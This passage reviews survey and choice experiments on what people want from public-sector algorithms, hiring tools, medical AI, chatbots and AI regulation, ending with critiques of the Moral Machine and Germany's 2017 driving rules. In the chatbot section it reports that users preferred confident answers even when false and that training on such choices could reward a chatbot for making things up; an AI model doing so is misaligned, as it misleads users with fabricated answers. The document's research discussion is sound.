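König and colleagues conclude that people readily give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. The gains are small in percentage points but larger in relative terms. An algorithm that predicts 9.5% of burglaries instead of 5% predicts nearly twice as many. One that detects 91% of skin cancers instead of 85% misses 9 in 100 instead of 15. Someone who accepts less transparency in return for such gains is not indifferent to accountability.

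The true positive rate also leaves out false alarms. An algorithm that labelled every street as high-risk would predict every burglary but be useless to the police. Respondents did not see how often the algorithms raised false alarms, so their answers do not show how much transparency they would give up for a better algorithm overall.

### Sentencing algorithms without an accuracy figure

Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked 661 American workers on Mechanical Turk to compare algorithms that would help judges sentence offenders. The algorithms differed in the role of humans, the source of the data, the designer, the openness of the code, the number of records used in training and the number of facts considered about each defendant. The descriptions did not include accuracy, so the experiment could not show whether performance mattered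 more than these attributes.

Respondents most favoured algorithms trained on at least 500,000 records and those that considered 137 facts about a defendant. They also favoured open code and human involvement in the decision. The figure of 137 comes from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Waggoner and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid, who found that a program using two facts performed as well as COMPAS. Respondents seem to have treated the amount of data as a sign of quality, although it was a poor indicator in this case.

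*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, a 2019 working paper by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, found that the public cared little about several features that concern scholars. People also trusted algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew almost nothing about the algorithm. According to König and colleagues, the version published in 2022 shows that large datasets and a developer's reputation sway people, and that they care about having a human in the loop.

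| Study | Decision | Respondents | Could they reject both? | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Visas and parking permits | 1,958, UK | No | Accuracy, cost |
| König and colleagues, first study | Predicting burglaries | About 600, Germany | Yes | True positive rate |
| König and colleagues, second study | Predicting burglaries or skin cancer | 2,661, Germany | Yes | True positive rate |
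| Waggoner and colleagues | Criminal sentencing | 661, US | No | Amount of data, number of facts about the defendant |

### Do the ranges explain the disagreement?

Transparency had nearly half the effect of performance in the German burglary study, but only a sixth to a third of the effect of accuracy in the British one. Part of this difference may come from the attribute levels the researchers chose, since an average effect depends on the study's design as well as on people's opinions.

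In Britain, raising the price from £10 to £100 lowered support by 8 points for visas and 18 points for parking permits. The highest price shown was £1,000 for visas and £100 for permits, and going from £10 to the highest price had almost the same effect in both cases. Respondents may have judged each price against the others on the screen. They may also have cared more about the price of a parking permit because they might have to pay it themselves. In the article's list of attributes, the applicant pays the cost, but in its example of a visa question, the government does.

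König and colleagues tested this more directly in their second study by randomly assigning people to see true positive rates of either 5%, 10% and 15% or 85%, 90% and 95%. If people cared about proportions, going from 5% to 10% should matter far more than going from 85% to 90%, because it doubles the rate. It mattered only somewhat more, since transparency was worth about 4 percentage points of performance in the low range and just over 6 in the high range. People seem to have responded mainly to the absolute differences between the rates.

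Both ranges were 10 points wide, whereas the British accuracy levels span 19 points. A fairer comparison is therefore the value of transparency per point of performance. In the British visa results, 19 points of accuracy raised support by 18 points, so the 3-point effect of transparency was worth about 3 points of accuracy. The same calculation gives 5 to 6 points for parking permits. These figures are close to the German ones:

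| Decision | Transparency is worth about |
|---|---|
| Visas, UK | 3 points of accuracy |
| Parking permits, UK | 5 to 6 points of accuracy |
| Burglary and skin cancer, low range, Germany | 4 points of true positive rate |
| Burglary and skin cancer, high range, Germany | 6 points of true positive rate |

The match is rough, because dividing one average effect by another does not give a true rate of exchange, and accuracy is not the same as a true positive rate. Transparency also meant information on request in the British study, but insight for the organisation or testing by experts in the German one. Still, accounting for the ranges removes most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

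The ranges can't explain why openness looked more important in the American sentencing study, which had no performance attribute. More likely, respondents guessed how good the algorithm was from whatever they could see. They may have taken open code as a sign that the designer had nothing to hide. If Waggoner and colleagues had stated each algorithm's accuracy, the effects of transparency and data size might both have shrunk. An experiment could test this by randomly showing or withholding the accuracy figure.

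By the same calculation, having an official make most of the decision was worth about 4 points of accuracy in two of the British tasks and about 2 in the third. The right to appeal was worth between 9 and 21 points. A good appeals process would probably do more to make an automated permit system popular than having an official make most of the decision.

### Preferring a system and accepting it

Horvath and colleagues treat respondents' choices as a measure of acceptance, but both systems in every pair used AI. Someone who thinks that no computer should help decide on visas would still have had to choose one of the two systems, and would probably have picked the more accurate one or the one with an appeal. The results could have looked much the same even if every respondent had opposed using AI for these decisions.

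König and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing people to choose no algorithm. In their burglary study, people tended to prefer no algorithm to one that predicted 5% of burglaries, cost €6 and had neither transparency nor stakeholder involvement. If the same algorithm predicted 10%, they tended to prefer using it.

This apparent minimum standard does not seem to be fixed. In the second study, people who saw true positive rates of 5% to 15% were no more inclined to reject the algorithms than people who saw rates of 85% to 95%. König and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by others that one has just seen. They warn that policymakers could therefore present a weak algorithm as an effective one. Information about human performance also made little difference. In the first study, participants who learned that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries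 made almost the same choices as everyone else.

In *Algorithms in the public sector*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) measured acceptance separately, apparently among the same 2,661 people. After the comparisons, participants said how far they agreed with using such algorithms in policing or medicine. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.62 for predicting burglaries and 0.66 for predicting skin cancer, and roughly a fifth of people fell below the midpoint. Support was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher among those who had seen algorithms with true positive rates of around 90% than among those who had seen rates of around 10%.

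A 5-point difference swayed people when they compared two algorithms side by side, but an 80-point difference hardly affected their general support. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest this is because people don't know what counts as good performance. Another possible reason is that the questions were about using algorithms in general. A participant could reasonably support using algorithms to predict skin cancer while thinking the ones in the survey were useless.

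Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that context matters much more than performance. People who trusted the institutions in charge were more supportive, as were those who cared more about security or health. But the researchers compare the effect of performance with the gap between the lowest and highest possible levels of trust or concern, and few people are at these extremes. A more typical difference in trust, one standard deviation, goes with a difference in support of about 0.03, no more than the effect of performance. General discomfort with technology was more clearly associated with support, at about 0.09 per standard deviation for policing. The researchers randomized only performance, so trust may not cause people to support the algorithms.

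The alternative to an algorithm is often a human official, and people's views of officials differ too. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, compared AI and human officials in one conjoint experiment. Respondents, especially those from racial minorities, preferred officials from minority groups to AI. A survey that offers only "a human" cannot detect this preference, because each respondent has to imagine who the human is.

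### What respondents imagine

It is also unclear what respondents understood by human involvement. The British survey described an administrator who processes an application "with 75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". This could mean that the administrator decides a quarter of cases alone or contributes a quarter of the points in a score. Even the fully automated systems were described as having an administrator who processes the application, so some respondents may have assumed that a person would catch any mistakes. That would make human involvement look less valuable than it is.

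In the British results, greater human involvement raised fairness ratings slightly for visas and had no clear effect for parking permits, so there is little sign that people take a human in the loop as a promise of fairness. How much the human adds depends on how officials treat the algorithm's advice, since an official who always follows it gives an applicant no more protection than the algorithm alone. Officials' views may also not match the public's, as *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) found among people who work in criminal justice.

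The role people imagine themselves in could also matter, as it did for passengers and pedestrians. König and colleagues introduced the burglary algorithms as a way to improve public safety, so participants probably thought of themselves as possible burglary victims, not as residents of a street that the police watch more closely. The British respondents judged work visas that most of them would never need. *Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation* instead reports a conjoint experiment with Black Americans, a group with a particular stake in the issue. The experiment covers the overall effects of automated systems and their effects on one group relative to another.

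The purpose of a decision also affects how people see it. In *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, Raviv (2025) ran several experiments in a national American survey and found that people were more likely to accept algorithms in decisions designed to assist someone. König and colleagues found little difference between policing and health care, but they had described both algorithms as helpful. They also cite research by Starke and Lünich on algorithms at the highest levels of political decision-making, in which citizens cared little about performance and wanted either strong accountability or no algorithm at all.

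Most respondents probably knew little about such systems. Wenzelburger and colleagues acknowledge that many participants spent too little time on the introduction to take it in. The British survey took place almost three years before ChatGPT was released, so its respondents had much less experience of AI than people have now.

A conjoint experiment also shows people every feature of a system at once, which rarely happens in real life. Someone who receives a letter refusing a parking permit, for example, may never learn how accurate the system is. To test what people look for when they have to find the information themselves, Waggoner and colleagues hid each feature of a sentencing algorithm behind a box and gave respondents 15 seconds to click on the boxes they wanted to read. The 231 people who completed this part clicked almost at random, although slightly more of them began with the role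 of humans. Their preferences in the main experiment may therefore have depended on seeing every feature at once.

Researchers can make the choice more concrete by showing people a working example. For *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, researchers in Norway designed a prototype of a welfare service that uses AI and interviewed 20 people about it. Their attitudes were mostly positive, partly because they trusted the government. However, 20 interviews in a country with high trust in government are weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

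None of these experiments compared people's answers with what they do when a government uses such a system on them. Real failures can provoke much stronger reactions than people report in a survey. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting fraud in child benefits led to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Researchers have made such comparisons on other subjects. König and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto checked conjoint answers against Swiss votes on whether to naturalise immigrants. The study showed the importance of a sample that represents the relevant population. A council could run a similar check by letting applicants for parking permits choose between an automated decision and an official's, then comparing their choices with a survey of the same residents. It could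 not do this for predictive policing, because residents can't choose individually which algorithm directs the patrols on their street.

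## Choice experiments on hiring tools, advice systems and AI regulation

In the British survey about visas and parking permits, human involvement had little effect on which system people chose. It had a much larger effect on job seekers comparing systems that would judge their own applications.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* reports an experiment with 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The AI could decide alone, screen applicants before a human decided, or make suggestions to a human who decided. It could wrongly reject 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. A system could also offer a "meaningful explanation", a human evaluation from the start for anyone who asked, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. These are the average effects:

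| Change in the system | Effect on being chosen, in points |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
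| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Dividing these effects by the effect of the error rate, as with the public-service experiments, makes an appeal equivalent to lowering the error rate by about 11 points, which is within the British range of 9 to 21 points of accuracy. But a human decision-maker is equivalent to about 19 points here, compared with 2 to 4 in Britain. The wording might explain this gap, because the American participants were told plainly that a human decides, whereas even the fully automated British systems seemed to include an administrator. The job seekers also had more at stake than people judging visas they would never need. The range of error rates cannot explain the gap, because it was almost the same width in both studies.

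### Whether appeals matter only because they correct mistakes

The researchers wanted to know why applicants value appeals. If people want an appeal only because it can reverse a wrong decision, they should want it more when wrong decisions are common.

If applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they would expect 5 in every 100 qualified applicants to have a rejection reversed when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. Each percentage point of error reduced support by about 1.4 points, so offering appeals should add about 7 points of support in the first case and 21 in the second.

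This did not happen. The researchers had decided in advance to count a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the change for appeals was within 3 points. The changes for the opt-out and the audit were also negligible by this standard. The preference for a human decision-maker, if anything, weakened, from 28.5 points at the lowest error rate to 23.9 at the highest, though this drop was not significant in an alternative analysis.

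Error correction could still fit the result for appeals if applicants expected appeals to reverse no more than about a tenth of wrongful rejections. But at an error rate of 20%, such a weak appeal would add only about 3 points of support, far less than the 15.6 the researchers measured.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction theory, but it doesn't show that people value appeals for their own sake. The researchers note that applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Respondents may also have counted the good features in each column without considering how they work together, which would produce a constant effect whatever their reasons for wanting an appeal. A better test would state how often appeals succeed. If applicants still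 preferred a system whose appeals never changed the outcome, error correction could not be the reason.

The low value applicants place on an audit is relevant to New York City, where the law requires employers to audit certain hiring tools for bias. Employers must also explain how to request an alternative process, but they do not have to provide one. Applicants would evidently rather have something they can use themselves. An audit may still protect them more than they realise, because it can reveal a pattern of discrimination across thousands of decisions that a single rejected applicant cannot see.

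### Explanation and accuracy in medicine

Several surveys seem to show that patients care more about explanations than about accuracy. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had 1,027 Danish adults make 12 choices among three medical AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. They gave each attribute an importance score, which is roughly the gap in appeal between its best and worst levels as a share of all such gaps. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore:

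| Attribute | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the AI is responsible | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Explanation | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Testing for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Performance | 6.6% | about 9% |

Performance scored low partly because every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor, while some gave no explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including a system worse than a doctor would probably have given performance more weight, but they left it out because they did not expect hospitals to adopt one.

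Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, used a wider range. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine an AI diagnosing a rash from a photograph. Raising its performance from worse than a general practitioner's to better than a specialist's increased support by 32.5 points, more than any other change. Matching the general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of those points, and improving from there accounted for the other 13.4. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points, so Americans also cared more about a human presence than about performance gains beyond an ordinary doctor's level. The experiment did not include explanations.

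People tend to choose accuracy over explanation when they have to trade one for the other, at least in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discuss an issue before voting on it. The 36 jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. 86% chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 92% chose it for matching kidneys. For recruitment and criminal justice, most jurors gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy.

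*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts these votes with a conjoint survey in which dermatology patients gave explanation a weight of 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. The review concludes that preferences depend heavily on context. The jurors' different votes on medicine and criminal justice support this, but the two methods also differ because the jurors had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, which conjoint respondents can often avoid.

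### Eleven principles in four countries

Governments, companies and charities have published many lists of ethical principles for AI. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested which of these principles users care about. They recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia through one online platform and 205 in China through another, then excluded ten participants. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and made 11 choices between pairs of systems. Each system displayed four of 11 principles.

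Privacy had the most influence on choices, followed by justice and fairness, and then transparency. Participants most readily gave up solidarity and sustainability, followed by freedom and autonomy. But none of the principles made much difference. Judging by the published fit, the basic model typically gave a probability of about 51% to the system a participant chose, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing for country and type of use raised this to only about 52%.

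The results varied by both country and use, and the differences between countries look slightly larger. The weight on avoiding harm was 0.05 for loans, 0.09 for education and 0.29 for medicine, and it ranged from 0.04 in China to 0.36 in Australia. Carroll and colleagues assigned the three uses at random, so the use probably caused the differences between them. The cause of the differences between countries is less clear, because they could not assign countries at random and the Chinese participants came from a different platform.

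Chinese participants gave significantly less weight than the overall average to six principles, including privacy and fairness. They may care less about these principles, or they may have chosen less consistently, which would weaken all the effects. Fairness and transparency had the most influence on choices in China, while privacy ranked only fifth. This ranking suggests a real difference in priorities, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

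Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their choices. The largest, with 47% of the sample, gave significant weight only to responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. That suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, because the responsibility option described developers accepting legal liability and a policy supporting whistle-blowers, and did not mention regulators. People who found the systems hard to tell apart, or who clicked without reading, would also show almost no preferences.

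### What "fairness" leaves undefined

Participants in the four-country experiment saw three statements under "justice and fairness": the designers had intended the system to operate fairly, it prevented bias or discrimination, and people could appeal its decisions. Someone who chose this system may have wanted any of the three, so a designer cannot use a single weight for fairness to decide which to prioritize. The hiring experiment tested appeals and bias audits as separate attributes, and an appeal had more than twice the effect of an audit.

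The statements also don't define fair operation. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict this perfectly, it could approve exactly those people, so that everyone who would repay gets a loan. Or it could approve 65 people from each group, so that both groups have the same chance of a loan. It would then have to reject 15 people in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to 15 in the second who would not. People could call either policy fair, and the survey doesn't show which one participants had in mind.

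No system could fully meet other principles, such as "non-maleficence", under which the AI "avoids any harm, even unintentional". A real cancer test can miss fewer tumours by sending more healthy people for biopsies, and its designers must decide how many biopsies are acceptable. A preference for avoiding harm does not help them decide, because missed tumours and unnecessary biopsies are both harmful. The systems also did not differ in price or accuracy, so respondents never had to give up either to get a principle they wanted.

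It is also unclear what participants thought they were giving up. A system that did not display solidarity might still have respected workers' rights, which was one of the statements used to describe solidarity. Carroll and colleagues deliberately described only good features, and suggest that future research could include violations. People might ignore a promise to respect workers' rights but refuse to use a system they knew violated those rights.

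The word "explanation" has similar problems. The hiring experiment offered a "meaningful explanation" without giving an example. The Danish survey offered decisions as explainable as a doctor's, but doctors vary in how well they can explain a diagnosis. Researchers could show respondents an actual explanation for a rejected application or a diagnosis and vary its length and detail.

### Privacy and conduct in chatbots

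Breaking a principle into specific practices can change the conclusion. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two subscription plans, or neither. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, compared the effect of each feature with the effect of price to estimate what it was worth:

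| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| The company does not train its models on conversations | $2.97 |

Users who say they want privacy may therefore mean mainly that they don't want people reading their conversations. They would pay $9.45 to prevent this for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. "Human involvement" is also ambiguous, since job applicants wanted a human to make the hiring decision, while chatbot users would pay to stop humans from reading their conversations.

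The dollar figures are better evidence of how people rank these concerns than of what they would pay, because only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so the figures apply only to trade-offs between plans that people would accept.

Few choice experiments have studied how a chatbot should behave in conversation. Brauner notes that many research groups studying how people use computers have not yet adopted conjoint analysis as a standard method. One sound example is *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026). In this study, 414 Americans first picked the most and least important ways for a health-care provider to communicate. The researchers then used the six most important in a choice experiment about chatbots with 268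 people. Participants particularly wanted a chatbot that reflects back what they say and asks about several symptoms.

Most other experiments treat chatbots as products. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 Americans about chatbots for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) registered an experiment on whether people would use an assistant from a public institution instead of one from a private company.

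There seem to be no good choice experiments on when a chatbot should refuse, admit ignorance or defer to its user. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people react to actual replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, while the user's intentions accounted for almost none. Refusals scored worse than full compliance on all seven measures of users' perceptions, but the gap was smaller when the chatbot explained why it was refusing.

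An attribute called "honesty" would probably be very popular in a choice experiment, but it would tell respondents whether an AI is honest, which they often cannot know in a real conversation. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), researchers included false answers without identifying them. Users preferred definitive answers even when these were wrong. They may have mistaken confident answers for true ones, so this does not show that people want falsehoods. But a company that trained a chatbot on such choices could reward it for making things up.

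In a survey by Britain's AI Security Institute, 68% agreed that a customer-service chatbot should make clear whether it is human or artificial. Yet *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that people were 0.13 points less satisfied, on a five-point scale, with a medical message labelled as written by AI than with one labelled as written by a human. That difference is small, and people can want to know the source of a message even if knowing makes them like it less.

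### Who should govern AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people in seven countries about regulation rather than the behaviour of particular systems. In December 2025, respondents compared proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

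These preferences are about who should make the rules and for what purpose, not what a system should do. Someone may want the government to regulate police AI to make it safer without having a view on how many false alarms it should be allowed to raise. Two people who favour government regulation could even want opposite rules, if one wants to ban facial recognition and the other wants to expand it.

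The clearest preference was for safety over innovation. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first won 44%. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time when the aims differed. The same calculation gives only about 53% for governments over firms and for international over national rules.

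The weaker preferences also varied between countries:

| Country | Aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
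| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Respondents' preferences depended less on what AI was used for than on the country. They favoured safety by similar margins in all three areas. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace AI, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare.

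The researchers conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, conflicts with public opinion, including in the United States. The results support this conclusion for general priorities. But "safety" is as broad a term as "fairness", and in warfare it could mean the safety of soldiers, civilians or the country. The proposals also left out what people would have to give up for safety. A respondent who chose safety over innovation might reject a specific rule that delayed a medical treatment or closed a local employer. Someone could also favour innovation and still want a ban on weapons that select their own targets.

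## Whether survey results should decide how machines behave

If a survey finds that most people want self-driving cars to spare children before adults, a government can use the result in three ways. It can forecast how people will react to cars that ignore age. It can weigh the result alongside legal and ethical advice when it writes the rules. Or it can order manufacturers to do what the majority wants, which needs far stronger justification than the other two uses. Critics of the Moral Machine experiment mostly object to the third use, while its researchers mostly defend the first two.

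### The case for each use

The argument for forecasting is based on the need for public acceptance. Awad and colleagues point out that self-driving cars will be adopted only if people buy them and everyone else tolerates them on the road. If ethicists agreed on a rule that citizens rejected, people might keep driving themselves, in which case the ethicists' work would be useless.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and self-driving cars would halve that number if everyone switched. If a rule for how the cars handle dilemmas saved about five more lives a year but put off a tenth of buyers, about 50 more people would die each year because those buyers kept driving themselves. On this argument, public opinion matters even when it is mistaken, just as a doctor has to consider whether patients will take a medicine.

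The claim that people who dislike a car's rules will refuse the car is weakly supported. Bonnefon and colleagues found such reluctance in 2016, but only by asking people how likely they were to buy. The Moral Machine team has also tested whether seeing the dilemmas makes people more negative about self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had found no evidence of this, though they accepted that people may dislike particular solutions. For example, they forecast that people in the Netherlands and Singapore might accept a rule giving jaywalkers less protection, but that it might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain. They based this forecast on differences in how strongly players favoured lawful pedestrians, not on any measure of anger.

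Survey results are easier to defend as advice than as binding decisions. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, not a referendum, but that experts do this better when they know what the public thinks. They can then prepare to explain an unpopular decision, or use public opinion as a tie-breaker when they cannot agree. Officials who do not ask the public have to guess and may be wrong, as employees of the food charity in Pittsburgh were when they assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives.

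When they built their voting system, Noothigattu and colleagues argued for letting the public's choices set the rule. A car has to act in a dilemma, and philosophers have not agreed on principles for what it should do. Adding up people's opinions at least produces an answer, and the people at risk seem to have a better claim to decide than the company selling the car. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, notes that three of the Moral Machine's authors also worked on this proposal, although one of them, Edmond Awad, had said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive. There was therefore some reason to suspect that a description of opinion would be turned into an instruction.

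### A popular rule can be wrong

The bioethicist John Harris argues in *The Immoral Machine* (2020) that knowing what the public prefers does not give anyone moral permission to program cars accordingly. Moral Machine players favoured executives over homeless people, for instance. A company that built this preference into its cars could not defend the resulting deaths by pointing to the number of players who shared it.

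Hubert Etienne objects on similar grounds in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020). According to LaCroix's summary, Etienne argues that such projects rely on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that opinions about these dilemmas may change a great deal over time.

Awad and colleagues can point to their 2018 statement that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". This answers Harris when surveys are used for forecasting and advice, because a government can learn about a prejudice without acting on it. Harris's objection still applies to anyone who wants the survey to set the rule.

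An online survey lacks most of what gives a parliament its authority. Citizens have some reason to obey even a bad law, because everyone had a vote and can try to change the law later. A defender of using survey results directly could argue that they too have authority even when they are wrong. But the players did not know they were voting, most of the people at risk did not take part, and no court could strike down a result that violated someone's rights.

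### Single crashes and general policies

Each Moral Machine dilemma asks a player to decide about one crash, while a programmer's decision applies to every crash of that kind, in thousands of cars. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that this difference undermines the experiment, because a general policy has structural effects that nobody can see in a single case.

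In a single crash, it may seem fair for the person who ignored the signal to bear the risk. As a policy, a rule against jaywalkers would put most of the danger on people who live where roads are wide and crossings are few, and it would reduce the pressure on cities to build more crossings. Someone choosing between two groups of pedestrians in an experiment has no reason to think about either effect.

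Focusing on whom a car should hit can also distract from faults that kill people. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to LaCroix, the car's software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to person to other object, and had no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. Designers can learn from the Moral Machine how much protection the public thinks a jaywalker deserves, but this car failed because it did not identify what was in front of it.

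Awad and colleagues agree that carmakers should concentrate on safety, and think social scientists should study the dilemmas so that engineers do not have to. They also argue that small choices about lane position add up to a pattern of deaths over millions of journeys, which is a policy question in Jaques's sense. Researchers can ask people about such patterns directly, as some of the experiments on risk do. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to turn answers about single crashes into a general rule, but a much weaker reason to reject surveys altogether.

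### First reactions and considered judgements

Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin wrote to *Nature* in 2019 that the Moral Machine experiment is no basis for policymaking. They object to treating raw choices as considered judgements. A participant who responds to 13 accident scenarios has not heard the arguments for equal treatment, learned how cars detect pedestrians, or had to defend an answer to someone who disagrees.

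There is good evidence that the preferences people report can change. Some people interviewed about kidney patients changed their view of which attributes were relevant while explaining their decisions, and many people choose differently when they repeat a survey a week later.

The usual remedy is deliberation, as in the British citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explanation. But a few dozen jurors cannot represent a country as precisely as a large random sample, and the organisers choose which experts the jurors hear. A government could combine the two methods, using a large survey to find the questions that divide the public and a jury to study them.

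Awad and colleagues hoped in 2018 that governments would organise their own consultations, so their position here is close to that of their critics. Raw choices may even be better evidence for predicting how the public will react. After a fatal crash, most people will react to the news without having studied the ethics of risk, so a regulator who wants to predict that reaction should not ask only people who have spent a weekend discussing the subject.

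### Rejecting the options or the system

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi examine the algorithms that some American cities use to assign children to public schools. Parents rank the schools, and the algorithm tries to give as many families as possible a school they want. Robertson and Salehi argue that satisfying individual preferences can hinder social justice when good places are scarce. A parent can rank one underfunded school above another but has no way to ask for better schools.

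Surveys on kidney allocation or self-driving cars have the same limitation. Respondents asked which of two patients should get a kidney cannot call for more donors, and those asked which of two people a car should hit cannot call for a lower speed limit. Their answers may then look like consent to a system they would have rejected.

Researchers can solve part of this problem by adding answers. Bigman and Gray let people ask for equal treatment, and König and colleagues let them choose no algorithm at all. But somebody still has to think of the alternatives beforehand, and choosing from a list is a poor substitute for proposing something new. Robertson and Salehi regard individual preferences as a useful signal, but they also want people to have more expressive ways to take part. The food charity came closer to this, because the people whose preferences it modelled also discussed how the system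 should work.

### Testing survey results against ethical theory

If survey results can be wrong but still useful, a government needs a way to decide which ones to follow. In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed one called "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". Reflective equilibrium is a method in moral philosophy associated with John Rawls. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seem less secure until the two fit together. Savulescu and colleagues apply this method to a whole society, using survey data as the judgements about cases.

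They hold that public attitudes cannot determine policy directly but that policymakers should not ignore them. The weight of an attitude depends on how much reasonable disagreement there is. Public opinion should have little influence where the main ethical theories agree, and much more where they conflict and each side has good arguments.

The following is a rough illustration of how the method might sort four of the Moral Machine's results:

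| Players' preference | What ethical theories imply | Use of the survey result |
|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Most theories support it when the people are otherwise in the same position | Confirms the rule |
| Young over old | Theories that count years of life support it, while those that stress equal worth oppose it | Could tip the balance |
| High status over low | Hardly any theory supports it | Set aside |
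| Women over men | Hardly any theory supports it | Set aside |

This answers Harris's objection, because the comparison with theory would rule out a popular prejudice. It also explains why a regulator might follow the public on one attribute and overrule it on another without being arbitrary.

The outcome depends heavily on who decides which disagreements are reasonable, though. Someone who believes that everyone's life has equal worth regardless of age may think the public should have no say on the question in the second row. A committee that chose the theories could steer the outcome almost as easily as one that ignored the survey. The method also gives no formula for weighing public opinion, so two careful committees could reach different rules from the same data.

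### What German and European authorities decided

In June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine article reported its survey results, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for the federal transport minister. According to the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers.

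Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property when an accident is unavoidable. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create a risk on the road must not sacrifice people who had no part in it.

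| Players' preference | Germany's 2017 code |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Required |
| More people over fewer | Possibly allowed as general programming, but not required |
| Young over old | Prohibited |
| Women over men | Prohibited |
| Fit over large | Prohibited |

Awad and colleagues think policymakers should know that saving the larger number of people would be popular, since rule 9 leaves that option open. They also doubt that protecting uninvolved people would suit every country, because players in countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who cross illegally.

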